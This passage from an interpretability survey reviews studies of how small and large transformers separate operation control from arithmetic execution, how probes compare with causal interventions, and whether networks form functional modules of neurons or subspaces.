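The model then selects one of them and adjusts it for any carry or borrow. The selection depends on the operator and the sign of the answer, and the sign must itself be calculated. In 325 − 329, for example, the first two pairs of digits are equal, but in the last pair 5 is smaller than 9, so the answer is negative. After writing the minus sign, the model reads it from its own output to select the remaining digits. Part of the control comes after part of the calculation, as with the jump instruction in the machine that Giannou and colleagues built.

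In a six-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped in detail, two attention heads in the first layer prepare all three results at most answer positions. A different head there reads the operator and the sign. The model therefore uses partly separate components to read the instruction and to prepare the digits, but the same components prepare digits for both operations.

Sharing was also extensive in a larger model that they had initialised with the weights of a trained adder. They counted "nodes", meaning an attention head or a whole MLP layer at one token position. The finished model used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the adder:

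| Nodes used for | All 96 | The 48 from the adder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 |

At least 34 of the 48 inherited nodes must serve both addition and positive-answer subtraction, since 42 and 40 total 34 more than 48. The 35 nodes that addition doesn't use serve only subtraction. Mixed models trained from scratch also shared nodes between operations. But these counts are coarser than the neuron lists from Llama, because two operations can share an MLP layer but use different neurons in it.

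The inherited adder also changed. In two other models, Quirke and colleagues restored some of the adder's original weights every 100 training steps. Restoring only the attention heads left 8 subtraction errors per million, while restoring the MLPs as well left 3,120. The comparison isn't exact because the models had different numbers of heads, but it suggests that learning to subtract mainly requires changes to the MLPs. Even with both restored, the error rate was only about 0.3%, though that model had spare layers where a separate subtractor could have formed.

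### Is the operator signal small?

Quirke and colleagues directly tested how the six-digit mixed model chooses between addition and subtraction. When they replaced the full state that feeds the last layer's MLP, a subtraction digit changed to the correct addition digit in 96% of cases, so this MLP must be able to finish either operation. Steering along a single "operator direction" never changed the digit, and they conclude that control in this model is high-dimensional.

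The experiment rules out the simplest controller, a single direction like *s*, at least at this point in the network. It doesn't rule out a small subspace, because no results are reported for anything between one dimension and the whole state. In Qwen, the selector for real and painted colours needed up to four dimensions to work every time. The 96% also doesn't establish that only the operation was transferred. This network prepares the sum and the differences in parallel, so copying the full state could transfer a prepared addition digit as well as the instruction to use it.

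The model had compact representations of carries and borrows. The two kinds of subtraction stored the borrow along nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9. The direction for the addition carry was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about 0.21. So addition and subtraction use the same final MLP, but it receives their carry and borrow information along different directions. This is the reverse of the simplest account, in which the operands share a format and the operator has its own small signal. All these results come from one model and one training seed.

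In another experiment on that model, Quirke and colleagues kept only the nodes that their map had marked as useful and neutralised the rest. Addition kept 89% of its accuracy, but subtraction fell to about 50% for positive answers and 37% for negative ones. The errors separated the two jobs, because the model still wrote the right sign every time but got particular digits wrong. The researchers traced these errors to about ten attention heads that deliver the borrow, and restoring those heads brought subtraction back to at least 94%.

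This resembles the second row of the double-dissociation error table, in which the model picks the right operation but carries it out wrongly. However, the sign is an imperfect indicator of the operation, because additions and subtractions with positive answers both begin with a plus. This experiment has no counterpart to the first row, in which damage to a controller makes the model carry out the wrong operation correctly.

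### Which swaps remain to be done

With "7 + 3" as the base, the experiments so far cover these cases:

| What the swap should move | Donor | Expected answer | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, along with everything else in the patched part | 7 − 3 | 4 | Stolfo and colleagues (whole layers), Quirke and colleagues (whole state) |
| Operands or answer, within one operation | 9 + 2 | 11 | Feucht and colleagues (operand and answer subspaces), Baeumel and colleagues (neurons for one digit), Juan and colleagues (answer subspaces) |
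| Operation only | 9 − 2 | 4 | None |
| Operands only | 9 − 2 | 11 | None |

Only the last two rows would distinguish a separate controller from a state that mixes the operation with its operands. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) changes the operation in word problems by replacing "gave her" with "took", but its patches replace only numerical values.

Gemma would be a good model for filling the empty rows because it handles both operations well and the subspaces for its answers are already known. The search would have to move to layers before about 35, where the answer is not yet readable, and target the operation and operands instead of the result.

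## A case where the expected intermediate values are present but not used

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers on prompts that ask for the digit at a given position in a number. The position acts like a control input, because changing it changes the answer while the number stays the same. Linear probes suggested that the networks work through the same steps as the standard formula, but interventions showed that they don't pass the results of those steps on to the place where the answer forms.

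### Picking out one digit

Each prompt gives a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a digit position *D*, counted from 0 at the right. The network has to convert *N* to base *B* and report the digit at that position:

digit = ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

The half-brackets mean rounding down. Dividing by *B*ᴰ moves the wanted digit to the units place, rounding down removes the digits to its right, and taking the remainder removes the digits to its left. For 255 in base 16:

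| *D* | *B*ᴰ | *N* / *B*ᴰ | Rounded down | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 00 |

Both digits are 15 because 255 is 15 sixteens plus 15. Programmers write this number as FF, but the network outputs each digit as two decimal characters. In the last row, the requested position is beyond the highest digit, so the right answer is 00.

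*D* is ambiguous in the same way as *k* in the "add *k*" experiments. In one causal model it selects a rule, such as "report the second digit from the right", and in another it is the exponent in the formula. The task is harder than the lookup in *Assign and Add* because the digits to choose from don't appear in the prompt and the network has to compute them.

The networks have ten layers, numbered 0 to 9, and a residual stream of 384 dimensions. Three of them, trained from different seeds, averaged 99.83% accuracy on the test questions. Each test question paired a number and a base that never appeared together in training, though both had appeared in other pairs. The networks predict the first character of the answer at a marker that ends the prompt, and the second character at the position of the first.

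### What the probes suggested

In the test prompts, *D* comes after *N* and *B*, so the token that holds its value can read both of them through attention. A natural guess is that the network uses this token to do the division:

1. The *D* token reads *B* and forms *B*ᴰ.
2. It reads *N* and forms the quotient, *N* / *B*ᴰ, rounded down.
3. The output positions read the quotient and take its remainder modulo *B*.

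The probe results fit this account well. Darade and Thorat trained linear regressions to predict each quantity from the residual stream at every token and layer. At the *D* token, the regressions predicted *B*ᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The quantities also appeared in the expected order. *B*ᴰ became easy to read in early layers, predictions of the quotient improved in later ones, and the answer appeared late, at the output positions.

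Some of these quantities were already highly decodable before training, when the network could not do the task. An untrained transformer still mixes its inputs through random attention and MLP weights, which produces many random non-linear functions of them. A regression can often combine these functions to predict the quantity being decoded. A linear model given *N*, *B* and *D* directly did much worse, so the high decodability was not due to the quantities being simple functions of the inputs.

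That is particularly easy for *B*ᴰ. The probes' data contained at most ten different bases, which allow no more than 58 combinations of *B* and *D*, while the regression had 384 dimensions. If each combination produces a sufficiently distinct state, a linear readout can assign every one its correct value even if the network never computed the power. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a similar effect in language models. On three numeric tasks, probes of an untrained model scored 0.86 to 0.89, compared with less than 0.56 when the labels were shuffled. The probe probably learns a value for each number from its token, since the same numbers appear in its training and test data.

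Darade and Thorat therefore also report how much training closed the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score. For example, a rise in R² from 0.80 to 0.96 would close 80% of the gap. Training changed what the probes could decode, and in a sensible order, so the probe results aren't just an artefact of the random starting weights.

A probe can also have a high R² and still make large errors. The quotients range from 0 to 999, and their standard deviation is about 250 by a rough calculation, mainly because *D* = 0 leaves *N* undivided. An R² of 0.96 then allows a typical error of about 50. The digit depends on the exact quotient, so an output position that received only the probe's estimate would usually produce the wrong digit. The network might encode the quotient more precisely in a form that a linear probe misses, but the R² alone is not evidence of that.

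### What the output positions read from *D*

If the output positions take the quotient from the *D* token, blocking their attention to that token after the quotient has formed should lower accuracy. Darade and Thorat blocked this attention in some layers and left everything else intact. Accuracy was 99.75% when they blocked layers 4 to 9, but fell to 35.06% when they blocked layers 1 to 9. So the output positions have received the necessary information from *D* by the end of layer 3, and the later improvement in the quotient has almost no effect on them.

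The network could probably reach about 35% accuracy without knowing *D*. Each pair of *N* and *B* has about four possible questions on average, so a network that always gave the answer to one of them would be right about a quarter of the time, and more often when digits repeat, as in 255.

Reading *D* in layer 0 isn't enough, even though the token's value is there from the start. The training data suggests a plausible explanation. Each field begins with a tag (the letter N, B or D), and the training prompts put the three fields in all six possible orders, so a "1" in the *D* field starts out looking much like a "1" in *N* or *B*. Attention in layer 0 can combine the "1" with its tag, but the output positions can't read the result until layer 1. *Assign and Add* found the same sequence, in which one layer labels a number and the next uses the label to find it.

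Blocking shows when the output positions read the *D* token but not what they read. To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions get from the *D* token with those from a donor prompt, in every layer. They left the *D* token's own state and everything the output positions read from other tokens unchanged. This interchange intervention acts on a route between tokens instead of on a subspace. It uses no learned directions, which rules out the false positives that come from optimising **R**.

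Each donor differed from the receiving prompt in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer. The second condition matters, because going from *D* = 0 to *D* = 1 for 255 in base 16 would give 15 either way. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for digit 1 of 300 in base 16. Since 300 is 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, the answer is 2. What the patch does to this answer depends on what the route carries:

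| Content of the route | Donor has *N* = 255 | Donor has *B* = 10 | Donor has *D* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *B*ᴰ | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Quotient, rounded down | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Finished digit | 15 | 0 | 1 |

The 14s arise because the output positions would combine the donor's information with the original base. If the route carried *B*ᴰ, for example, the output positions would divide 300 by 10 instead of 16, then take the resulting 30 modulo 16, which is 14.

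The results matched the first row. Donors with a different *N* or *B* left the answers unchanged, and donors with a different *D* produced the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore take *D* from this route, but not *B*ᴰ or the quotient, although a probe can read both of those values at the same token.

The 99.84% is the less informative of these results, as the table's last column suggests. When the two prompts share *N* and *B*, they differ before the answer only in the *D* token, so replacing everything the output positions read from that token makes their calculation identical to the one in the donor's own run. The figure is therefore the network's accuracy on the donor prompts, and would have been the same if the route had carried the quotient. It still shows that the patch worked, which makes the absence of any effect from *N* and *B* convincing.

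The outcome of a narrower patch was not guaranteed. In a smaller network with five layers, replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 63.43% of cases and the original answer in 21.42%, so a single early layer carries much of the information about *D*. The full patch produced the same pattern in this network as in the larger ones.

Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quotient at the *D* token is a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so if those weights help the output positions combine *N*, *B* and *D*, they may also produce related quantities at any other token that can attend to the same inputs.

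### Separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D*

The patches test only the route from *D*. To see how the rest of the information reaches the answer, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output positions. They blocked the connection from each earlier token, first in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept a connection if blocking it reduced accuracy by more than two percentage points, and recorded how many layers it needed. They then repeated the search from each token whose connection they had kept.

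They then blocked every attention connection that the search had not kept and ran the network on the test questions. The circuit contained about 20% of the candidate connections, with each connection counted separately at each layer, and answered 93.40% of the questions correctly. Of the 18 connections that appeared in at least one of the three networks' circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

In these circuits, *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output positions mostly by separate routes and combine only there. The *D* token has little access to *N* and *B*, so it should not be able to form a good quotient. The network still answers most questions, which supports the patching result with a different kind of intervention.

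The circuit is sufficient for most of the network's performance, but other circuits might be too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, a function that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The search found 85 different circuits with perfect accuracy. The agreement between Darade and Thorat's three networks makes a chance result unlikely, but all three searches tested connections one at a time. If two connections could each replace the other, the searches might drop both. The loss of about six percentage points also means that something outside the circuit contributes to the answers.

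### A selective control route, but no executor

The interventions indicate that the *D* token is closer to a controller than to part of the executor. It specifies which digit the output positions should produce, and any information it carries about *N* and *B* has no effect on them. From the probes alone, a researcher would have assigned the token to the executor, as the place where the network does the division.

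This selectivity is the most useful result for the controller hypothesis. *B*ᴰ is decodable from the *D* token in early layers, around the layers where the output positions read that token, but changing *B* there doesn't affect the answer. So either the attention heads that carry *D* read directions that depend very little on *B*, or later layers don't use the part that does. Neither possibility identifies a controller subspace. The patch replaced complete keys and values, and part of the separation comes from the prompt format, which gives *D* its own token.

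A stricter test would use a donor prompt that differs from the receiving prompt in all three inputs, as "9 − 2" differs from "7 + 3". For example, the donor could be digit 2 of 255 in base 10, whose answer is 2, and the receiving prompt could be digit 1 of 300 in base 16. If the route carries only *D*, the model should output 1, which is digit 2 of 300 in base 16. The results of the three separate patches make this outcome likely.

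The experiments show much less about the executor. *N*, *B* and *D* all reach the output positions, which produce the right digit, but Darade and Thorat did not analyse the calculation in between. The output positions may themselves compute *B*ᴰ and the quotient in the stages the formula suggests, or they may use a method that thoroughly mixes *D* with the numbers. The evidence rules out the *D* token calculating a quotient and passing it on, but leaves open whether the network uses the formula.

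Even that conclusion may depend on how the networks were trained. In four of the six field orders, *D* comes before *N* or *B* or both and can't read what follows it, so the *D* token could hold the quotient in only a third of the training prompts. Training on every order therefore favors doing the calculation at the output positions, which can always read all three fields. A network trained only on the order *N*, *B*, *D* might actually do the division at *D*. Large language models fall somewhere in between, since people write the same problem in several orders but some are far more common than others. These networks are also small and were trained only on this task.

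### Reading a value where it matters

Other models also represent values at places where they don't use them. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The answer depends on the country, which the model never writes. At the last token, a probe could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, yet replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer. At an earlier token, swapping only the directions that encode the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than swapping random ones. Showing that a value is unused at one place in the network therefore doesn't show that it is unused elsewhere. The model doesn't use the quotient at the *D* token, but the quotient might be essential at the output positions.

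*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies a task where the model predicts closing brackets in nested strings such as "([{}])". Probes could decode the nesting depth at each position, but removing the directions they used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

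This parallel is weaker than it first appears, because a model can choose the right closing bracket without knowing the depth, whereas the formula for a digit requires the quotient. Probes could also read the distance between matching brackets, and removing the main directions for it had almost no effect. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened directly on queries and keys, they found that these directions help determine where attention goes. Removing a subspace can therefore have little effect even when the model uses it.

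Linear probes sometimes detect only the values that a task requires. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer on two tasks. Its input was three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a token that specified the task. The first task required *a* mod 29 and *b* mod 31, and the second required *a* mod 29 and *c* mod 23. At the final token, linear probes could read the two remainders that the current task required but not the third, and a variant of DAS gave the same result. Only non-linear probes could also read the third.

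The task token in that network is also a control input, since it determines whether the attention layer computes a remainder for *b* or for *c*. When Lepori and colleagues removed the weights that compute the shared remainder, the network failed at both tasks. When they removed the weights for *b*, it failed at the first task but kept some performance on the second, and removing the weights for *c* did the reverse.

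Two differences in method may explain why these probes did better than the ones at the *D* token. They were scored on the exact remainder, so a rough estimate of a large number could not produce a high score. They were also applied to the final token, where the network produces its answer, and a value computed there is more likely to be used in the answer than one computed earlier in the prompt.

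## Modules across whole networks: neurons or rotated subspaces

A network that separates control from arithmetic may also separate other functions, such as grammar and reasoning. Two studies from 2026 look for modules on this larger scale. Saha and colleagues search for subspaces that serve different functions, even if every neuron contributes to both. The other study ranks individual neurons by their importance to 46 tasks.

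### Separable functions in shared neurons

Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, *a* and *b*, that the network uses for different purposes:

*n*₁ = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

*n*₂ = −0.8*a* + 0.6*b*

If *a* is 5 and *b* is 10, the neurons' activations are 11 and 2. Each neuron depends on both quantities, but a linear readout can recover either one: 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5, and 0.8 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 10.

Setting the first neuron to zero damages both functions, because the readout for *a* becomes −1.6 and the readout for *b* becomes 1.2. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) damages only *a*. The state has a value of 5 along that direction, so the removal subtracts (3, −4) and leaves (8, 6), which gives 0 for *a* and still gives 10 for *b*. The two functions are therefore on separate axes, but those axes are rotated relative to the neurons.

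Saha and colleagues turn this into three tests. Each test looks for a transformation of a layer's activations that puts one function in one block of coordinates, a second function in another block, and everything else in a third. The tests differ in the transformations they allow:

1. A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds if different neurons serve the two functions.
2. An *orthogonal* map rotates the space, so it succeeds if the functions occupy perpendicular subspaces, as in the example.
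3. An *invertible* map can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

The tests are nested because every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible.

Changing the neurons to *n*₁ = *a* + 0.6*b* and *n*₂ = 0.8*b* shows what the third test adds. The same values of *a* and *b* now give the state (11, 8), in which *a* contributes (5, 0) and *b* contributes (6, 8). Subtracting either contribution leaves the other intact. Removing one of a pair of perpendicular directions can't do this for both variables. If (1, 0) is removed, *b* can still be read correctly, but removing the perpendicular direction (0, 1) leaves (11, 0), from which *a* reads as 11 instead of 5.

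The two quantities lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which score 0.36 on the overlap measure described earlier. A researcher using the right skewed coordinates could therefore change a controller and an executor independently even if the two overlap a good deal.

The limit on stretching matters because, for any two directions that aren't parallel, some invertible map can separate them. The condition number is the ratio between a map's largest and smallest stretch. It is 1 for a rotation and 2 for the map in this example, but would be about 115 if the two directions were one degree apart. A condition number that high means small errors in the activations can become large errors in the recovered quantities.

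### The double dissociation index

Saha and colleagues ran their ablations on recurrent networks, which update a single state of 256 units at every time step, and removed one subspace at each step. They scored the results with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(*L*₁, *L*₂) − max(*S*₁, *S*₂), 0)

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the intended effects, the accuracy each task loses when the experimenters remove its own subspace. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the side effects, the accuracy each task loses when they remove the other task's subspace. The index is the smaller intended effect minus the larger side effect, or zero if that difference is negative.

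In one experiment, the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue that tells it which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies for ten networks with tanh units, using the invertible map:

| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

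The intended effects are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. (Averaging the index over the separate networks gives 0.26.) The index nominally runs from 0 to 1, but because guessing is right half the time on this task, damage that reduced the network to guessing could produce an index of at most about 0.37. The measured 0.28 is most of that maximum. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero in these networks for every subspace size Saha and colleagues tried.

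The main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks at once. It compared the two tasks mentioned earlier, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks had softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, and others had tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1:

| DDI | Separate neurons | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
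| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

For the first column, Saha and colleagues assigned neurons to tasks by how much each neuron's activity varied from trial to trial on each task. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied much more on one task than on the other. In the tanh networks, only 30% did, and removing them caused side effects at least as large as the intended effects. Searching for a better assignment raised the tanh score only to 0.08.

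In the softplus networks, the invertible map did slightly worse than the rotation, even though every rotation is also an invertible map. This is possible because Saha and colleagues trained each map to make one subspace sufficient for one task and the other sufficient for the second task, rather than training it on the index itself. They then ran the ablations on new trials.

Two controls tested whether a flexible map would produce separation in any network. On the motion and colour task, random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned ones scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.01. The second control is stricter because its maps went through the same optimisation as the learned ones. Both results suggest that the separation comes from the networks, not the maps.

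### Why a shared executor scores zero

One pair of tasks in the 11-task networks comes close to having a controller and an executor. In the first task, the network compares two stimuli. In the second, it makes the same comparison but has to ignore stimuli on another channel. Saha and colleagues describe the second task as the first task's comparison plus gating that selects the relevant input. The gating would be a controller in the sense that it determines the inputs, and the comparison would be the executor. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for this pair was only 0.048 with softplus units and 0.002 with tanh units.

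A shared executor should produce this result. Suppose that damage to the comparison lowers scores on both tasks by 40 points, while damage to the gating lowers the second task's score by 40 points and doesn't affect the first. Both intended effects are 40 points, but the worse side effect is also 40, so the index is zero. The index would also be zero for a completely entangled network, in which any damage lowers both scores by 40 points. The four losses distinguish the arrangement that the controller hypothesis describes from a network with no modules, even though the index doesn't, because only a modular network would have a kind of damage that doesn't affect the first task.

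The motion and colour task also has a controller-like signal, the cue that selects which evidence to report. Linear regression found a single direction that predicts the cue almost perfectly (R² above 0.999), yet removing this direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues interpret this as information that is present but not causally necessary. A simpler explanation may be that the network doesn't need the copy of the cue in its state, because it receives the cue as input at every time step.

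Part of the control signal could also be in the remaining coordinates. Removing all of them lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points. Damage to a controller should have this effect, but so would damage to any other computation that the tasks share. The type of error could distinguish these explanations. If the damage affects selection, a network asked about motion should tend to report the colour evidence correctly. If it affects a shared decision process, the answers should match neither kind of evidence well.

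### Retrieval in image and language models

In the abstract, Saha and colleagues extend the ablation claim to image and language models, where they report that content separates from style, and grammar from meaning. But their experiments on those models used retrieval, and the appendices contain no ablation of the models' subspaces. They acknowledge this in their discussion and name a behavioural test as the natural next step. No published criticism of the paper seems to have appeared by October 2026.

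For the language test, Saha and colleagues trained the maps on sentences paired with a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, and with a sentence that has the same grammatical structure but different words. Then, for each new sentence, they searched each subspace for the nearest neighbour among 71 candidates. To test for meaning, they used one paraphrase and 70 sentences with the same structure. To test for grammar, they reversed the proportions.

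Scores compare how often the intended subspace finds the right kind of match with how often the other subspace does. A score of 1 means that only the intended subspace ever succeeds, and 0 means that the two do equally well. The image test was similar, with photographs redrawn in different artistic styles:

| | Content (Swin-Base) | Style (Swin-Base) | Grammar (GPT-2 XL) | Meaning (GPT-2 XL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
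| Separate neurons | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible map | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Swin-Base is an image transformer and GPT-2 XL is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pattern was similar in most of the other models, but none of the maps could isolate style well in ResNets, an older family of image networks. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base, the scores fell to around zero. The method also failed to separate an image's exact content from its category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

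This is good evidence that the models represent these properties in linearly separable form but, like a successful probe, it doesn't establish that the models use the subspaces. The evidence is particularly indirect for the language models, because Saha and colleagues averaged each sentence's vectors over all its tokens before looking for subspaces. A language model doesn't compute that average when it predicts the next token. An ablation would have to apply the learned map at individual tokens, where the same subspaces might not work.

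### Ranking neurons by attribution patching

The 46-task study covers six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Its four groups of tasks correspond to four networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each prompt has a slightly different partner with a different answer, such as "132 − 129 =" (3) and "130 − 129 =" (1).

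The direct way to measure a neuron's importance would be to swap its activation between the two prompts and see how the model's preference for the right answer changes. But Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.8 million MLP neurons, and each would need its own run for every pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on both prompts, works backwards through the network once to compute gradients, and gives each neuron the score

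(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the original and 0.5 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.2, its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The estimate is exact if the preference depends linearly on the activation, but it can be wrong where the network's response levels off.

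A neuron scores high only if it both responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer. Using either criterion alone might give different modules. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange et al. grouped units separately by what they respond to and by what they affect, and found little agreement between the two groupings.

For each task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons (1,311 to 2,523 neurons). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

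For lists of equal length, these overlaps mean that two tasks share about 23% of their important neurons if they are from the same domain and about 6% if they are from different domains. Two random lists would share 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share nearly 60 times as many as expected by chance. Sharing is denser within domains, but the domains don't divide the network into cleanly separated sets of neurons. The difference also shrinks as the lists grow. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps are 14.1% and 10.2%.

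Baeumel and colleagues called the addition and subtraction circuits largely distinct because their neuron lists shared only 9% to 20% of neurons. The 46-task study counts tasks that share 23% on average as members of one module. The lists come from different models and cover different fractions of the neurons, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But whether an overlap of about a fifth counts as "shared" or "separate" evidently depends on what the researcher compares it with.

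### Damage within and across domains

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers took the neurons listed for one task and replaced their activations while the model did a different task. The new activations came from the second task's alternative prompt, so they favoured the wrong answer. On average, this lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

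| Domain | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because it has the most tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average losses would be about 19 and 2.4 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

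The losses also depend on the kind of damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.2. Replacement supplies misleading values that can push the model towards the other answer, whereas zeroing only removes information. So these neurons can change the answer, but the model can often answer correctly without them. Zeroing affected tasks in other domains much less (0.7 points), so the selectivity doesn't depend on the misleading values.

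The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to check that the method doesn't create domains by itself. GPT-2 can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The prompts alone therefore don't produce the pattern. However, GPT-2 usually prefers the same answer for both versions of a prompt, so a method based on the contrast between them has little to detect.

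Tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. Neuron overlap also matched the domains more closely than prompt similarity did. The researchers grouped the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. Clustering by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39, with a model built to compare the meanings of sentences, and 0.04 with Qwen's own input vectors.

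This control compares prompts but not answers. The neuron scores come from the last token before the answer, and all nine arithmetic tasks have numeric answers, so some of the shared neurons may help write numbers rather than calculate them. That can't explain the whole formal domain, which also includes logic problems answered "Yes" or "No" and programs that return words. Comparing tasks with the same kind of answer but different kinds of reasoning would help measure the effect.

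One example in the study resembles the pattern in the error table proposed earlier for a controller and an executor. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the language neurons set to zero, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. With the physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The two interventions caused different errors within a single task, which is more relevant to the hypothesis than a difference between tasks. But this is only one question, and the researchers had to zero 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% to make the effects visible.

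The study describes this organisation as mirroring the human brain's. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* finds clusters of modules in language models but not the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and it instead likens their organisation to that of bird and small-mammal brains. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* uses a third kind of unit, sparse features extracted from the MLP layers of two small Gemma 3 models, and finds modular communities among features that tend to be active together. Features can be active together without having the same function, so these communities are weaker evidence of function than the ablations.

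### From domains to operations

The two main studies seem to disagree about neurons. Saha and colleagues found almost no separation between individual coordinates in GPT-2 XL, while the 46-task study found modules made of individual neurons in much larger models. This is probably partly because they examined different coordinates. Those in GPT-2 XL belong to the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, whereas an MLP neuron applies its own non-linear function, which makes it a more natural unit. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, since tanh units are also non-linear and still showed no separation.

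The functions also differ. A model has to process a sentence's grammar and meaning at once. The 46 tasks mostly come with different prompts, so the model can use some neurons for one domain and leave them inactive for another.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* presents a theory that predicts networks will give variables separate neurons if the combinations of values the networks encounter are "sufficiently spread", even if the variables are correlated. Arithmetic appears to meet this condition, because almost any pair of numbers can occur with a plus or a minus sign. The theory would then favour separate neurons for the operation and the operands, but its tests did not include language models doing arithmetic.

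Neither study compares control with execution inside arithmetic. The 46-task study places arithmetic, logic and code in the same domain, and several of its tasks mix addition and subtraction. A formal-reasoning module could therefore contain a controller and a shared executor, a separate circuit for each operation, or a mix of both. The study also ranks only MLP neurons, so it would miss a controller made of attention heads, such as the three heads that carry *k* in Llama.

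Attribution patching could still be useful here with different pairs of prompts. In the arithmetic tasks, the partner prompt changes a number. A researcher could score every neuron twice for "7 + 3", first against "7 − 3" and then against "7 + 2". Neurons that belong only to the controller should score high in the first comparison and low in the second, while neurons that compute the answer should score high in both. If no neurons scored high only in the first comparison, the operation might still have its own subspace, since the tanh networks kept two functions in separate directions even though individual neurons contributed to both.

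## Whether separate subspaces imply separate circuits

Even if the operation has its own subspace, it may not have its own circuit. A subspace is where the network stores a value, and a circuit is the set of heads, neurons and weights that compute and use that value. In the two-neuron switch, for example, the operation and the digit lie along perpendicular directions, but each neuron reads both.

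The difference matters for an idea much broader than the controller hypothesis: that researchers can divide a network's computation into parts, understand the parts one at a time, and then combine the explanations. This depends on at least four assumptions:

1. Different variables occupy subspaces that researchers can separate.
2. Different weights process those variables.
3. The network uses the same part wherever it needs the same function.
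4. The parts interact in few enough ways for people to keep track of.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. For instance, a network with one adder for months and another for plain numbers would lack reuse but could satisfy the other conditions.

### Networks often keep independent variables apart

Suppose a network has to track five independent variables with three possible values each. Tracking the probability of every combination takes 242 numbers, because there are 243 combinations and their probabilities sum to one. If the network tracks each variable separately, it needs only two numbers per variable, or ten in total.

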